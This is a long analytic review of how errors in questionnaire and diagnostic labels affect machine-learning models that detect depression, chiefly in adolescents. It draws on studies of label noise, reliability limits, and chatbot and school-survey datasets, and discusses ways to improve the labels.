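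Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, a study of seven datasets, five of which were tables rather than images. They changed 20% of the positive labels in a disadvantaged group to negative and measured the gap between groups in the share of true positives the model found. The gap between men and women in income predictions grew from 8 to 21 percentage points, and the gap for chest X-rays grew from 1 to 9. In the two datasets whose other columns revealed least about group membership, the gap did not grow significantly even when they changed every positive label in the group.

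They then tested whether more data from the disadvantaged group would help. When a fifth of that group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of training made the gap slightly smaller in six of eight comparisons, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs. With correct labels, leaving the group out usually made little difference. This suggests that recruiting more boys to train a depression classifier won't help much if they are just as reluctant to report symptoms on the same form.

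Noisy labels can also make a fair model look unfair, or hide unfairness. In the table above, a perfect detector appears to have a precision of 80% in one group and 50% in the other. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example of hidden unfairness in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's labels are wrong. Their classifier finds half of the positives in each group when measured against those labels, but when measured against the true labels it finds half in the first group and two-thirds in the second.

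### Errors that depend on how depressed someone is

The chance of a wrong label may also change with severity. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, extended the formula to error rates that vary from one input to another:

*q*(*x*) = (1 − *r₁*(*x*)) × *p*(*x*) + *r₀*(*x*) × (1 − *p*(*x*))

Here *r₁*(*x*) is the missed-case rate among depressed adolescents whose recordings resemble *x*. The two rates now have to sum to less than 1 for every *x*, not just on average. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives image-based medical diagnosis as the standard example of this kind of noise, since some images are harder to judge than others.

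The 2016 paper proves that the ranking still holds if, roughly, errors are most common among borderline cases and become rarer towards both extremes. Errors caused by a cut-off probably follow this pattern. An adolescent with a true score of 10 gets a negative label by understating one symptom by one step, while one with a true score of 22 can understate several symptoms and still get a positive label.

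Adolescents may not all conceal depression at the same rate. In Birmingham, the pupils with the lowest well-being were the most likely to say they would hold back if others could see their answers. Suppose one set of recordings has a true probability of depression of 50% and a missed-case rate of 20%, and another has a true probability of 90% but a missed-case rate of 60%, because the most depressed adolescents hide the most. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model learns a probability of 42.5% for the first set and 36.5% for the second. It therefore ranks the second set below the first, even though adolescents in the second set are more likely to be depressed. More data labelled the same way would not correct the ranking, because the model has already learned the labels correctly.

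Concealment has to be very strong to cause such a reversal. In this example, the missed-case rate in the second set has to exceed 53%. Suppose instead that the missed-case rates were 12% and 31%, the estimated shares of Birmingham pupils with higher and lower well-being, respectively, who would hold back if their parents could read the answers. The model would then learn 46.5% for the first set and 62.6% for the second. The order would be right, but a true gap of 40 points would shrink to 16. A smaller gap seems more likely than a reversal, though nobody has measured how missed-case rates change with severity in adolescents.

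### When the model and the questionnaire make the same mistakes

A depressed girl who marks "not at all" for every symptom may also post cheerful messages and give short, neutral answers in a recorded interview. Her label is wrong, and her messages and answers also make her look as if she is not depressed. A model trained on her data learns to connect cheerful messages with negative labels. If it then predicts that a similar girl in the test set is not depressed, and her label is wrong in the same way, the test counts the mistake as a correct prediction.

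Statisticians call errors like these *correlated*. The table illustrates their effect by comparing models in the worked case of 1,000 adolescents. Every model except the perfect detector flags 105 adolescents, 60 of whom are depressed.

| Model | Found, of the 60 depressed adolescents with a positive label | Found, of the 40 with a negative label | Healthy adolescents flagged | Measured recall | Measured precision |
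|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 60 | 40 | 0 | 57% | 60% |
| Errors unrelated to the label's | 36 | 24 | 45 | 36% | 36% |
| Misses mostly guarded adolescents | 52 | 8 | 45 | 52% | 52% |
| Copies the questionnaire exactly | 60 | 0 | 45 | 100% | 100% |

In the second and third rows, about 2 of the 45 healthy adolescents have a positive label, as expected by chance. In the last row, all 45 do.

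The last three models detect depression equally well, since each finds 60 of the 100 depressed adolescents and wrongly flags 45 others. But their measured recall rises from 36% to 100% as they find fewer of the 40 depressed adolescents the questionnaire missed. A team choosing among all four models by test results would pick the copy, which finds none of those 40, and rank it far above the detector that finds all of them.

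*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which researchers judge a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% against a reference test that finds only half of the true cases. If the two tests make unrelated errors, the new test's measured sensitivity is still 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people who have the disease, it rises to 96%. By these figures, the new test detects 96% of the patients the reference test found but only 64% of those it missed, and the study's results would not include the 64%.

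In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated several common accuracy measures with imperfect reference labels and found that they could be too low or too high, depending on how common the positive class was and on the nature of the errors. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a popular measure, could be fairly high even for a classifier no better than tossing a coin.

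The risk is greatest when the inputs and the label come from the same questionnaire. For example, a team might use a school survey's questions about sleep, loneliness, friendships and self-esteem to predict PHQ-9 scores from the same survey. Some pupils readily admit problems on any form, while others deny them. If this habit accounts for 30% of the variance in scores on each of two scales, the scales would correlate at 0.30 even if the things they were meant to measure were unrelated.

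The 30% figure is plausible. *From Willingness to Practice*, a study of primary school teachers who answered questions about critical thinking, attributed about 30% of the variation in their answers to collecting every answer on one self-report form. The survey was anonymous, and teachers were told there were no right or wrong answers. The study's estimate depends on the statistical model used, and depression items might behave differently.

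*Multimodal Prediction of Future Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents* found that most of the strongest predictors of later depression scores were other self-reports, ahead of brain scans and behavioral tasks. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because questionnaires are more reliable than those tasks, which could well be right. But self-reports would also rank higher if the adolescents' answering habits affected both those reports and the depression scores, and the ranking can't distinguish between the two explanations.

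Shared error can come from a passing mood as well as from concealment. If an adolescent fills in the form and records a voice sample on the same bad day, both will reflect that day. A model that detects the bad mood will match the label, although low mood on one day isn't depression. Recording the voice a week later would remove this source of agreement, but agreement could also fall because the adolescent's condition had changed by then.

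### The limit set by reliability

For models that predict the questionnaire score itself, random error in the score puts a limit on measured performance. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the rule more than a century ago:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the predictor)

PHQ-A scores in Mozambique had a reliability of 0.74 over one week. If a model's predictions correlated at 0.60 with adolescents' true severity, their correlation with scores this reliable would be 0.60 × √0.74, or 0.52. The model would explain 36% of the variation in true severity but only 27% of the variation in scores. Even predictions that matched true severity exactly would correlate at only 0.86 with the scores. This maximum is probably a little higher for recordings made on the same day as the form, because the one-week figure counts real changes during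 the week as error.

The loss can be larger than the formula implies. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) predicted people's test scores from brain scans, adding random noise to the scores to make them less reliable. When the reliability of a general cognition score dropped from about 0.9 to 0.6, the share of variation explained (R²) fell from 0.23 to 0.12. The formula predicts a fall to only about 0.15. The extra loss probably arises because training on noisy scores makes the model itself worse, in addition to the effect of noise in the test scores.

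More participants only partly made up for unreliable labels. Gell and colleagues added artificial noise to age, which people report almost without error, and then trained models to predict it. Training on 652 people with a label reliability of 0.81 gave about the same accuracy as training on the full sample of several thousand with a reliability of 0.49. A large dataset can therefore be less useful than its size suggests. Maxey, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics and text predictors of PHQ-2-measured depression using machine learning*, had data from 605,877 adults, but they caution that a form with only two questions may limit how well any model can separate people with depression from those without.

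High reliability doesn't rule out errors that repeat each time, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9 could still miss many depressed adolescents.

The ceiling also assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to the predictor, which may not have been true for the patients in Guangdong. Their PHQ-A scores had a retest correlation of 0.70, which should cap the correlation with any other measure at about 0.84, yet the scores correlated at 0.87 with another depression questionnaire. Chance may explain the excess, since the retest involved only 31 patients, but it could also come from habits of answering that affected both questionnaires.

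### What a test set of questionnaire labels can show

A test set labeled by questionnaire measures how well a model predicts how new people from the same population would answer the same questionnaire. Predicting those answers is useful for some purposes, such as estimating how many pupils in a district would score 10 or more without surveying all of them.

Testing against questionnaire labels can also show which of two models is better at detecting depression, as long as neither model's errors are related to the errors in the labels. In the worked case, models with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would score 0.71 and 0.66, which keeps them in the right order. But the difference between them shrinks by almost half, so the team needs a larger test set to be sure of it. It is also hard to check that the errors are unrelated, because the team would need to know which labels are wrong.

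*Calibration*, the usual test of a model's probabilities, doesn't reveal the label errors either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a probability of about 20% turn out to be positive. A model trained on the worked case would pass, because 21.5% of the adolescents it gave a probability of 21.5% would have a positive label, even though 30% of them were depressed.

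Differences between groups are equally ambiguous. The labeled rates of 12.5% and 9.5% could arise because two equally depressed groups differ in how much they hide, or because the questionnaire missed 40% of depressed adolescents in both groups and the true rates were 13.6% and 8.2%. A model that gave group B lower probabilities would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, but its test results would be the same in both. Jones and Glocker argue that more than one account of how a dataset arose can always fit the data, so someone with knowledge of the subject has to choose between them.

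Comparing a model's predictions with the labels to look for bias has a similar problem. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that outline objects in medical images, uses disagreement between model and label as a warning sign of biased labels. It acknowledges that disagreement can also come from the model's own mistakes, and that disagreement understates severe bias because a model that has learned the bias agrees with the labels. In the earlier table, the model that copied the questionnaire would match every label.

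If a detector flagged the 40 depressed adolescents with negative labels, all 40 would count as false alarms. A team that adjusted its model to reduce false alarms on this test set would be training it to miss these adolescents. To discover that the model had been right, someone would have to interview them and get answers they did not give on the questionnaire.

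## What have studies of depression models found about their labels?

The best test of a questionnaire label would be to train a model on it and then give the same people a diagnostic interview. None of the models described here was tested this way, so the evidence about their labels is indirect. It suggests that models predict questionnaire scores fairly well, especially from text in which people talk about their symptoms, and that among people seeking help, low scores are wrong more often than high ones. Most of this evidence comes from adults.

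### Do clinical labels give better models?

Zhang and Zhang's 2026 meta-analysis, *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, pooled 15 models from 11 studies that predicted depression from what people wrote or said. It accepted only a clinician's diagnosis or a PHQ-9 score as a label. This rule excluded 253 of the 440 papers assessed in full, which used weaker labels such as keywords in a post or a user's own statement that they had depression.

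The reviewers converted each model's sensitivity and specificity into a correlation between its predictions and the labels. The pooled correlation was 0.688 for the eight models with clinical labels and 0.500 for the seven with PHQ-9 labels. The difference is statistically significant (P = .03), although the reviewers call it non-significant in their conclusion.

The two groups also differed in the type of model used. Five of the eight models with clinical labels used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), but only one of the seven with PHQ-9 labels did. The rest were "shallow" models, such as logistic regression. The table compares the models by Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus 1), averaged from the published figures.

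| | Clinical label | PHQ-9 label |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 8 | 7 |
| Models using transcribed speech | 7 | 0 |
| Average score for reporting quality | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Youden's index, all models | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Youden's index, deep models only | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Youden's index, shallow models only | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Most of the advantage of clinical labels disappears among models of the same type. The type of model could explain nearly the whole gap, but these are simple averages of a few results, and one cell contains a single model, so the label may still make a difference.

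The samples probably differed too. In six of the eight models with clinical labels, between 50% and 55% of participants had depression. This even split suggests the researchers recruited one group of patients and one group of healthy volunteers. Such a sample contains few people who are grieving, anxious or just below the threshold for a diagnosis, and these people are the hardest for a detector to classify.

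One of these models had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 93.3%. In the DSM-5 field trials, a second clinician would have confirmed only about 37% of the first clinician's diagnoses of MDD. When a model agrees with a clinician so much more often than another clinician would, the cases were probably easy to diagnose. The model may also have read a transcript of the interview the clinician used to make the diagnosis.

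The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that replacing questionnaire labels with clinical ones would improve a model. To find out, a team would have to train the same model twice on the same people's words, once with each label, and test both versions against a separate interview.

### Checking scores against conversations

In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) predicted the PHQ-9 totals of 3,953 users of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, from their first week of messages. The users had filled in the questionnaire before their first conversation. The team adapted Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available language model, to output a number instead of text.

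Of the users who completed the form, 81.8% scored 10 or more. To get more examples, especially of low scores, the team added 2,413 users without a questionnaire and used language models to estimate their scores. These estimates made up 44% of the training labels.

On 422 users held out for testing, the predictions were off by 3.98 points on average and correlated with the real scores at 0.67. The AUC was 0.88 at a cut-off of 10. Predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of about 5 points if scores followed a bell curve, so the model's error was roughly a fifth lower. It put about 86% of users on the correct side of the cut-off, compared with 80% for calling everyone depressed.

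The team then examined the labels by giving another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the transcripts and PHQ-9 answers of 750 users from the training data. They asked it whether each user's conversation supported the score, contradicted it, or gave too little evidence to decide.

| PHQ-9 total | Users | Transcript contradicts the score | Same answer to all nine items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
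| 5–9 | 180 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| 10–14 | 178 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 15–19 | 167 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 20–27 | 174 | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| All | 750 | 10.1% | 7.1% |

About 54 of the 76 contradictions involved users who scored below 10, though fewer than a third of users scored that low. Thirteen of the 51 users in the lowest band answered "not at all" to every item, which is odd for people who had just signed up for a mental health chatbot.

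This differs from the validation studies in schools, where low scores were much more reliable than high ones. The difference comes from how common depression is in each group. If 75% of a group of people seeking help are depressed, and the PHQ-9 is as accurate as the PHQ-A was in Nepal, about 30% of the negative labels would be wrong, compared with 10% of the positive ones. With the same accuracy in a school where 5% are depressed, under 1% of negative labels would be wrong. The 33.3% therefore can't be applied to low-scoring pupils in an ordinary classroom.

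Several features of the audit could make its figures too high or too low.

- The AI judge saw each user's PHQ-9 answers before giving its verdict, which could have pulled it towards agreeing with them.
- The prompt told it to look hard for evidence against the score, which could have had the opposite effect.
- The paper reports no check of the verdicts by a clinician.
- The form covered the two weeks before sign-up, and some users may have felt better or worse during the week of chats.
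- A user who hid symptoms from both the form and the chatbot would not count as a contradiction.

Users scoring 0–4 were also overrepresented in the audited sample, making up 6.8% of it but only 3.2% of the whole dataset, even though the paper describes the sample as random. If the sample had matched the dataset's mix of scores, the overall rate of contradictions would have been about 8%.

The share of users who gave the same answer to all nine questions is also hard to interpret, because these users can only score 0, 9, 18 or 27. The band from 10 to 14 must therefore show 0%, however careless its users were. Tieleman and colleagues point out that contradictions and identical answers are most common at the two ends of the scale, where their model also makes its largest errors, and take this as a sign that noisy labels make prediction harder. But uncertain predictions tend to fall near the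 average, which produces large errors at both ends even when every label is right.

The model put only one of the 29 test users with minimal scores in the correct band, and it predicted scores of 10 or more for ten of them. Some of those ten may have been depressed people who denied it on the form. Others were probably mistakes, since the model was trained on few low scores.

All the researchers disclose that they work for Slingshot AI and own shares in it. The company wants to monitor symptoms without questionnaires, so it benefits from evidence that questionnaire answers are unreliable. The audit could still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want an independent one with clinicians as judges.

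### Psychiatrists who sided with the model

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) used clinicians in *DepressLLM*. They recorded 3,699 South Korean adults, 59% of them aged 60 or over, each describing one happy and one painful memory. They trained language models to predict each person's PHQ-9 total from the transcript. The best-known version had an AUC of 0.789 at a cut-off of 5 and 0.835 at a cut-off of 10.

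The model gives a probability to every total questionnaire score from 0 to 27. It adds up the probabilities on each side of the cut-off, a score of 5 or more, and predicts the side with the larger sum. Its confidence is the difference between the two sums. Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which the model was at least 95% confident but the person's actual score was on the other side of the cut-off. Both agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four.

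In ten of those 12 cases, the person had scored below 5 but both psychiatrists thought they were depressed. The psychiatrists suggested that some participants felt depression mainly as physical symptoms, or had little awareness of their own mood. One participant seemed to believe that everyone felt the same way. These explanations involve honest under-reporting, which a promise of privacy would not fix.

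The review is weaker evidence than its 12 to 0 result suggests. Both psychiatrists were co-authors, and they judged the model's predictions and explanations instead of making a diagnosis without seeing them. They reviewed only cases in which the model and the questionnaire disagreed, so we can't know how often they would have overruled a correct label. The 16 cases were also a small share of the model's roughly 200 errors on 740 test cases.

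The psychiatrists also commented, in several cases, that the transcript contained little about the person's current mood and that the model's prediction should have been less confident. One participant had talked about a son who had died, and the psychiatrists noted that distressing words are to be expected in such an account. The researchers had asked everyone for a painful memory, so a sad story is weak evidence of depression.

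Moon and colleagues also found that a model was more accurate when unclear cases were excluded. Its accuracy was 72.8% for all 740 people, 80.0% for the two-thirds with a confidence of at least 0.5, and 92.9% for the 11.5% with a confidence of at least 0.95. A study that recruits only obvious patients and healthy volunteers excludes many unclear cases from the start, which may partly explain why models with clinical labels look better in the meta-analysis.

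### Text that works like a second questionnaire

In a table, Tieleman and colleagues list results from other models that estimated depression from text. They arrange some of these results by how closely the estimates match a symptom score.

| Text | People | Correlation with the symptom score |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 120 | 0.29 |
| Facebook posts | 120 | 0.36 |
| Psychotherapy transcripts | 124 | 0.45 |
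| Clinicians' notes | 48,594 | 0.61 |
| Conversations with Ash | 3,953 | 0.67 |

The studies used different people and methods, and the one on psychotherapy used a different symptom measure, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. But the correlation tends to be higher when the text is about the person's mental health. This makes sense because someone who tells a chatbot that they can't sleep and feel worthless is reporting two PHQ-9 symptoms in their own words. DepressLLM fits this pattern. At a cut-off of 5, its AUC was 0.920 on a set of American interviews about symptoms and treatment, compared with 0.789 on Korean memories.

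A model that does well on such text may be relying on a second self-report by the same person, with the same errors as the questionnaire. The table can't show how often this happens, so a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a model detects depression better.

Those American interviews belong to a public collection called DAIC-WOZ, in which a human-operated virtual interviewer asks the questions. Tieleman and colleagues cite work by Burdisso and others (2024) showing that many models trained on it get their accuracy from the interviewer's prompts instead of the participants' answers.

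In a 2018 study of Instagram users, a model that used only the account owner's words had an AUC of 0.63. Adding followers' comments raised it to 0.73. The owner's habits of hiding or exaggerating are less likely to affect followers' comments than the owner's own words.

Reported results also depend on which version of a model a review quotes. Zhang and Zhang list a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 76% for a study of 91 people's diary entries. Tieleman and colleagues list 62% and 95% for the same study.

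### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can also add errors to a dataset to see how they affect models. Ku and Min (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Stability in Predicting Depression and Anxiety*, used a health survey of 4,180 French university students, 12% of whom had been diagnosed with depression. They trained five kinds of model to predict the diagnosis from answers about topics such as meals, money, exercise and smoking, then retrained them on data altered to imitate mistakes in students' answers.

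| Model | Recall, original data | Recall, altered data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 43% | 13% | 71% | 81% |
| Random forest (another tree method) | 11% | 0% | 86% | 87% |
| Logistic regression | 55% | 48% | 62% | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | 60% | 70% | 53% | 45% |
| Neural network | 17% | 10% | 82% | 84% |

In three of the five models, accuracy rose while recall fell. The random forest no longer found any depressed students, but its accuracy was 87% because about 87% of students had no depression. A team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the errors had improved its model. Even on the original data, no model beat the 88% accuracy of predicting that no student was depressed.

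The diagnoses seem to have stayed the same, since the share of depressed students barely changed. The simulation therefore shows the effect of errors in the answers a model uses as input, and errors in the labels would be a further problem. The lifestyle questions were also poor predictors. On the original data, no model's predictions had a kappa above 0.12 with the diagnoses, so wrong answers could not reduce accuracy much.

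### Who supplies the label in studies of adolescents?

Studies that model depression in adolescents have used labels from very different people. *What machine learning teaches us about depression prediction across the life course* (Geurgas, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used Add Health, an American study that has followed people since they were at school in the 1990s. *Predicting adolescent depressive symptoms using teacher-reported textual descriptions of abnormal behaviors* (Wumaierjiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used data from teachers and pupils in Tianjin, China. *Exploration of Adolescent Depression Risk Prediction Based on Census Surveys* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the National Survey of Children's Health (NSCH), which American parents and caregivers fill in.

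| Data | Who supplied the inputs | Who supplied the label | What counts as positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add Health, symptoms | Mainly the adolescent | The same adolescent, in the same survey | 15 or more on a 19-item symptom scale | 25% |
| Add Health, diagnosis | Mainly the adolescent | The same person, aged 24–32, from memory | A health care provider diagnosed depression in adolescence | 6% |
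| Tianjin | Teacher | Pupil | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 72% |
| NSCH | Parent or caregiver | The same parent or caregiver | A health care provider has ever diagnosed depression | 5–6% |

#### Symptoms and diagnoses in Add Health

Geurgas and colleagues had both questionnaire and diagnostic labels. The adolescents, aged 12 to 18, completed the CES-D, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms in the past week. The best model predicted who scored above the cut-off with an AUC of 0.845, while the AUC for diagnoses during adolescence was 0.788.

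The higher figure doesn't make the symptom scale the better label. The adolescents reported their symptoms and most of the predictors in the same survey, so a passing bad mood or a habit of denying problems could affect both. The strongest predictor of symptoms was whether the adolescent felt loved and wanted. Leaving out the questions closest to mental and physical health reduced the AUC only to 0.828, so overlap in what the questions asked explains little of the result. Answering habits could still explain some of it, because the adolescents answered the remaining questions too.

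The diagnosis label also has faults, because participants had to remember, often more than ten years later, whether a professional had diagnosed them and at what age. In the Australian study that used prescription records, about a third of people with signs of treatment for depression did not report a diagnosis.

The strongest predictor of a diagnosis was having had psychological counseling, and sex, race and traumatic experiences also ranked high. An adolescent normally needs contact with a professional to receive a diagnosis, so the model probably learned partly to predict who gets care. Race could predict a diagnosis because depression differs between racial groups, or because clinicians are less likely to see and diagnose adolescents from some groups.

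When the team used the same adolescent answers to predict depression in adulthood, the AUC fell to 0.661 for symptoms and 0.636 for diagnoses. Some of the fall may reflect changes in people's lives over that time, but some may also be because the predictors and the label were no longer collected on the same day.

#### Teachers' descriptions in Tianjin

The Tianjin study avoided that problem by taking the text and the label from different people. Its 178 teachers each chose up to five pupils who worried them most and described what they had noticed. The 441 pupils, aged 12 to 18, then filled in the PHQ-9. The best model, a random forest, used the teachers' descriptions to predict whether a pupil would score 10 or more.

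The model flagged 306 of the 316 pupils with a positive label, a recall of 97%, but also 42 of the 125 pupils with a negative label, about a third. The high recall is less impressive because flagging every pupil would have given a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 72%.

The paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports an accuracy of 91%, but the counts above give 88%. Those counts cover all 441 pupils, although the team says it held back a fifth of them for testing. One passage also swaps the numbers of positive and negative cases. The team balanced the two classes by oversampling the smaller one, which usually means copying examples. If it did this before splitting the data, copies of the same pupil's data could have ended up in both the training and test sets. The model's accuracy on new pupils could be much lower than reported.

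Wumaierjiang and colleagues argue that teachers' observations avoid the bias that arises when adolescents hide their distress. This is true of the inputs, but the labels still came from the pupils. Their own teacher had selected them to fill in the form, and they gave their names and classes on it. Some of the 42 false alarms could be depressed pupils who hid their symptoms on the form. Others may have had different problems that worried their teacher, such as conflict at home.

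#### Parents' reports in the NSCH

In the NSCH, the same parent or caregiver supplied both the predictors and the label. The data cover nearly 150,000 children aged 0 to 17 between 2020 and 2022. Each year, 5.1% to 5.7% of them had been diagnosed with depression at some point, according to the respondent. The negative class therefore includes every depressed adolescent whom no clinician had diagnosed.

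The predictors include reported anxiety, attention problems and whether the child had spoken with a doctor privately. These answers partly reflect how much contact a family has had with health services. A model trained on them may be good at predicting which children will get a diagnosis, but it would probably miss depressed children whose parents hadn't noticed anything.

Li, Wu and colleagues also made the two classes in their data more equal, partly by copying and adjusting the positive cases. This helps a model learn to detect a rare condition, but it inflates the predicted probabilities. Without a correction, if a model trained on equal numbers of positive and negative cases gives a child a 50% chance of having a diagnosis, the real chance is only about 5%.

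Models trained on the Korean and American school surveys would have another label, the pupil's answer to the single question about sadness and hopelessness.

### Labels from social media

For much of the past decade, many teams took their labels from social media instead of questionnaires or clinics. They searched for users who had written that they had been diagnosed with depression and compared them with other users. These labels take little work to collect, but they leave out anyone who never posts about a diagnosis and don't show whether the person is still depressed.

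In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) tested how well labels based on disclosed diagnoses hold up over time. They took a 2015 Twitter dataset of 477 users who had disclosed a diagnosis and 872 controls, and collected newer posts from the users they could still find. Simple models trained and tested on posts from the same period had an AUC of 0.71 for 2012–2015, 0.66 for 2015–2018 and 0.68 for 2018–2021.

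The drop could mean that some users had recovered or that their posts revealed less, and the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations. It also lost most of its controls, because the researchers could link only 172 of the 872 to newer posts, compared with 444 of the 477 users with a diagnosis.

The group with a diagnosis included many fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the control group included many accounts posting daily horoscopes. A model trained on such labels could therefore separate the groups partly by their interest in celebrities, which has little to do with depression.

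The number of papers that Zhang and Zhang excluded shows that weak labels remain common. Some papers also don't explain their labels clearly. In a bachelor's thesis, *Annotation Practices in Machine Learning Research On Depression*, Andrasz (2023) reviewed highly cited papers and the sources of their data. In 14 of the 95 papers that used a single dataset, she could not tell whether people had done the labeling.

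### Do the models work equally well for everyone?

In Add Health, models predicted adolescents' symptoms best when trained and tested only on girls, and worst when trained and tested only on boys. Noisier labels for boys would produce this pattern, and the Norwegian study suggests that boys and girls use some PHQ-9 items differently. But the explanation could be simpler, because the girls' models had a few extra predictors, including questions on menstrual health and sexual coercion, and the survey's questions may describe girls' depression better than boys'. The CES-D scores can't show which explanation is right, because the models were tested against those same scores.

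The gap between girls and boys was much smaller in the Tianjin sample than in an ordinary school survey. In Tianjin, 75% of girls and 67% of boys scored 10 or more, compared with 24% and 9% in Norway. Teachers had picked the Tianjin pupils they were worried about, and a boy may need to be visibly unwell before a teacher picks him. A model trained on this sample would have few examples of boys whose depression doesn't show in class.

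The largest gap comes from a study of race and Facebook posts by Rai and others (2024), which Tieleman and colleagues cite. Predictions from a model trained on White participants' posts correlated with PHQ-9 scores at 0.39 among other White participants but only 0.13 among Black participants.

Random errors in the labels are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. By Spearman's rule, a measured correlation is proportional to the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. If the PHQ-9's reliability were 0.8 among the White participants, it would have to be about 0.09 among the Black participants to cut the correlation to a third. At that level, a person's first score would barely predict their second. It is more likely that the two groups write about depression differently online, so that the words the model had learned to use were less useful for Black participants. A consistent difference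 in how the groups answer the PHQ-9 could add to the gap.

Tieleman and colleagues say that anyone using such models on whole populations should report how well the models work for different groups. Their own study of Ash gives no results by sex, age or ethnicity.

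## How can the labels, or the models trained on them, be improved?

No single remedy corrects every error in questionnaire labels. Privacy can help adolescents who fear being found out to answer honestly, but it won't fix the answers of those who tick boxes at random. Repeating the questionnaire averages out the effect of a bad day, but an adolescent who always denies her symptoms is still mislabeled. Statistical corrections can address several kinds of error at once, but researchers must first estimate how often the labels are wrong by giving some of the same adolescents a clinical interview.

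### Collecting better answers

The easiest improvement is to let adolescents answer in writing, out of sight of parents and staff. In the Pennsylvania clinic, the written form produced 3.5 times as many positive screens as a nurse's spoken questions. Preferring the written answers assumes that the extra positives are mostly honest, which nobody has checked with interviews. The dataset should also record how each person answered, because otherwise a model may treat a change of method as a change in depression.

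Adolescents also need to know who will read their answers and what would make an adult contact them. Radez, Waite and colleagues (2021), in *Using the 11-item Version of the RCADS*, describe one arrangement used in two English secondary schools. Pupils filled in paper forms in class, staff kept the answers confidential, and the researchers told the school's safeguarding team at once if an answer suggested a risk. Of the 1,237 pupils invited, 94% took part. That rate doesn't show that they answered honestly, since a pupil who knows that such answers are passed on can take part and still deny suicidal thoughts.

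Some pupils will hold back on a form that identifies them, but nobody can help a pupil who reports suicidal thoughts on an anonymous one. Full anonymity is often impossible anyway when the answers are used to train a model, because a voice recording or a social media account can identify the person.

A team could give a random part of its sample an anonymous form and the rest a named one, then compare the share of positive labels in each group. The difference would estimate how many positives the named form misses, though not which pupils hid their symptoms. Detecting a drop from 35% to 30% would take about 1,400 pupils per group. The anonymous form could end with a phone number and an offer to talk to someone, so that pupils who want help can choose to give up their anonymity.

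### Asking more than once

A single form covers one fortnight and reflects one day's mood. Mkhize, van der Westhuizen and Sorsdahl (2025), in *Investigating the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire for Adolescents (PHQ-A)*, retested 145 South African pupils aged 10 to 14 after two weeks. Agreement between the two sets of scores was only about 0.56, compared with 0.74 over one week in Mozambique. Averaging several forms gives a more reliable score. If one form has a reliability of *R*, then

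reliability of the average of *k* forms = *k* × *R* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*)

With an *R* of 0.56, the average of two forms has a reliability of 0.72 and the average of three has 0.79. The formula assumes that the adolescent's condition stays the same and that the errors on one form are unrelated to those on the next. Averaging therefore reduces errors from passing moods and random slips, but it doesn't correct for an adolescent who consistently hides symptoms.

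*Improving Screening Cut-Off Scores for DSM-5 Adolescent Anxiety Disorder Symptom Dimensions* (Hale, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2014) tested repeated screening with an anxiety questionnaire that 923 adolescents completed every year. For generalized anxiety, one screening produced 289 false positives, two produced 90 and three produced 26, while sensitivity stayed at 90%. The real gains are probably smaller, because the researchers had no diagnostic interviews and defined "high risk" from scores on the same questionnaire over several years. Each added screening therefore brought the results closer to the definition they were checked against.

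Asking very often causes its own problems. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that prompt people several times a day. In one, adults' response times fell by 32% within a week. In another, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. People also often report more distress the first time than later, though not every study finds this. Averaging repeated questionnaires may therefore give lower scores than using only the first, and a team without interviews can't tell which scores are closer to the truth.

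### Adding other reporters

Parents and teachers may notice symptoms that an adolescent hides or dismisses. How much their reports improve the label depends on the rule for combining them with the adolescent's. In the school of 1,000 with 100 depressed pupils, the questionnaire missed 40% of depressed pupils and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The table adds a parent's report that misses half of the depressed pupils and also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It assumes that parents' errors are unrelated to pupils' errors.

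| Rule for a positive label | Depressed pupils found | Other pupils flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil's form is positive | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Either report is positive | 80 | 88 | 48% |
| Both reports are positive | 30 | 2 | 93% |

Labeling adolescents as depressed if either their own report or a parent's indicates depression helps find hidden cases, while requiring both to indicate it is better when a team needs positive examples it can trust. Combining reports helps less if both reporters make the same mistakes. For example, a parent who knows only what a daughter has said will miss the symptoms she keeps to herself.

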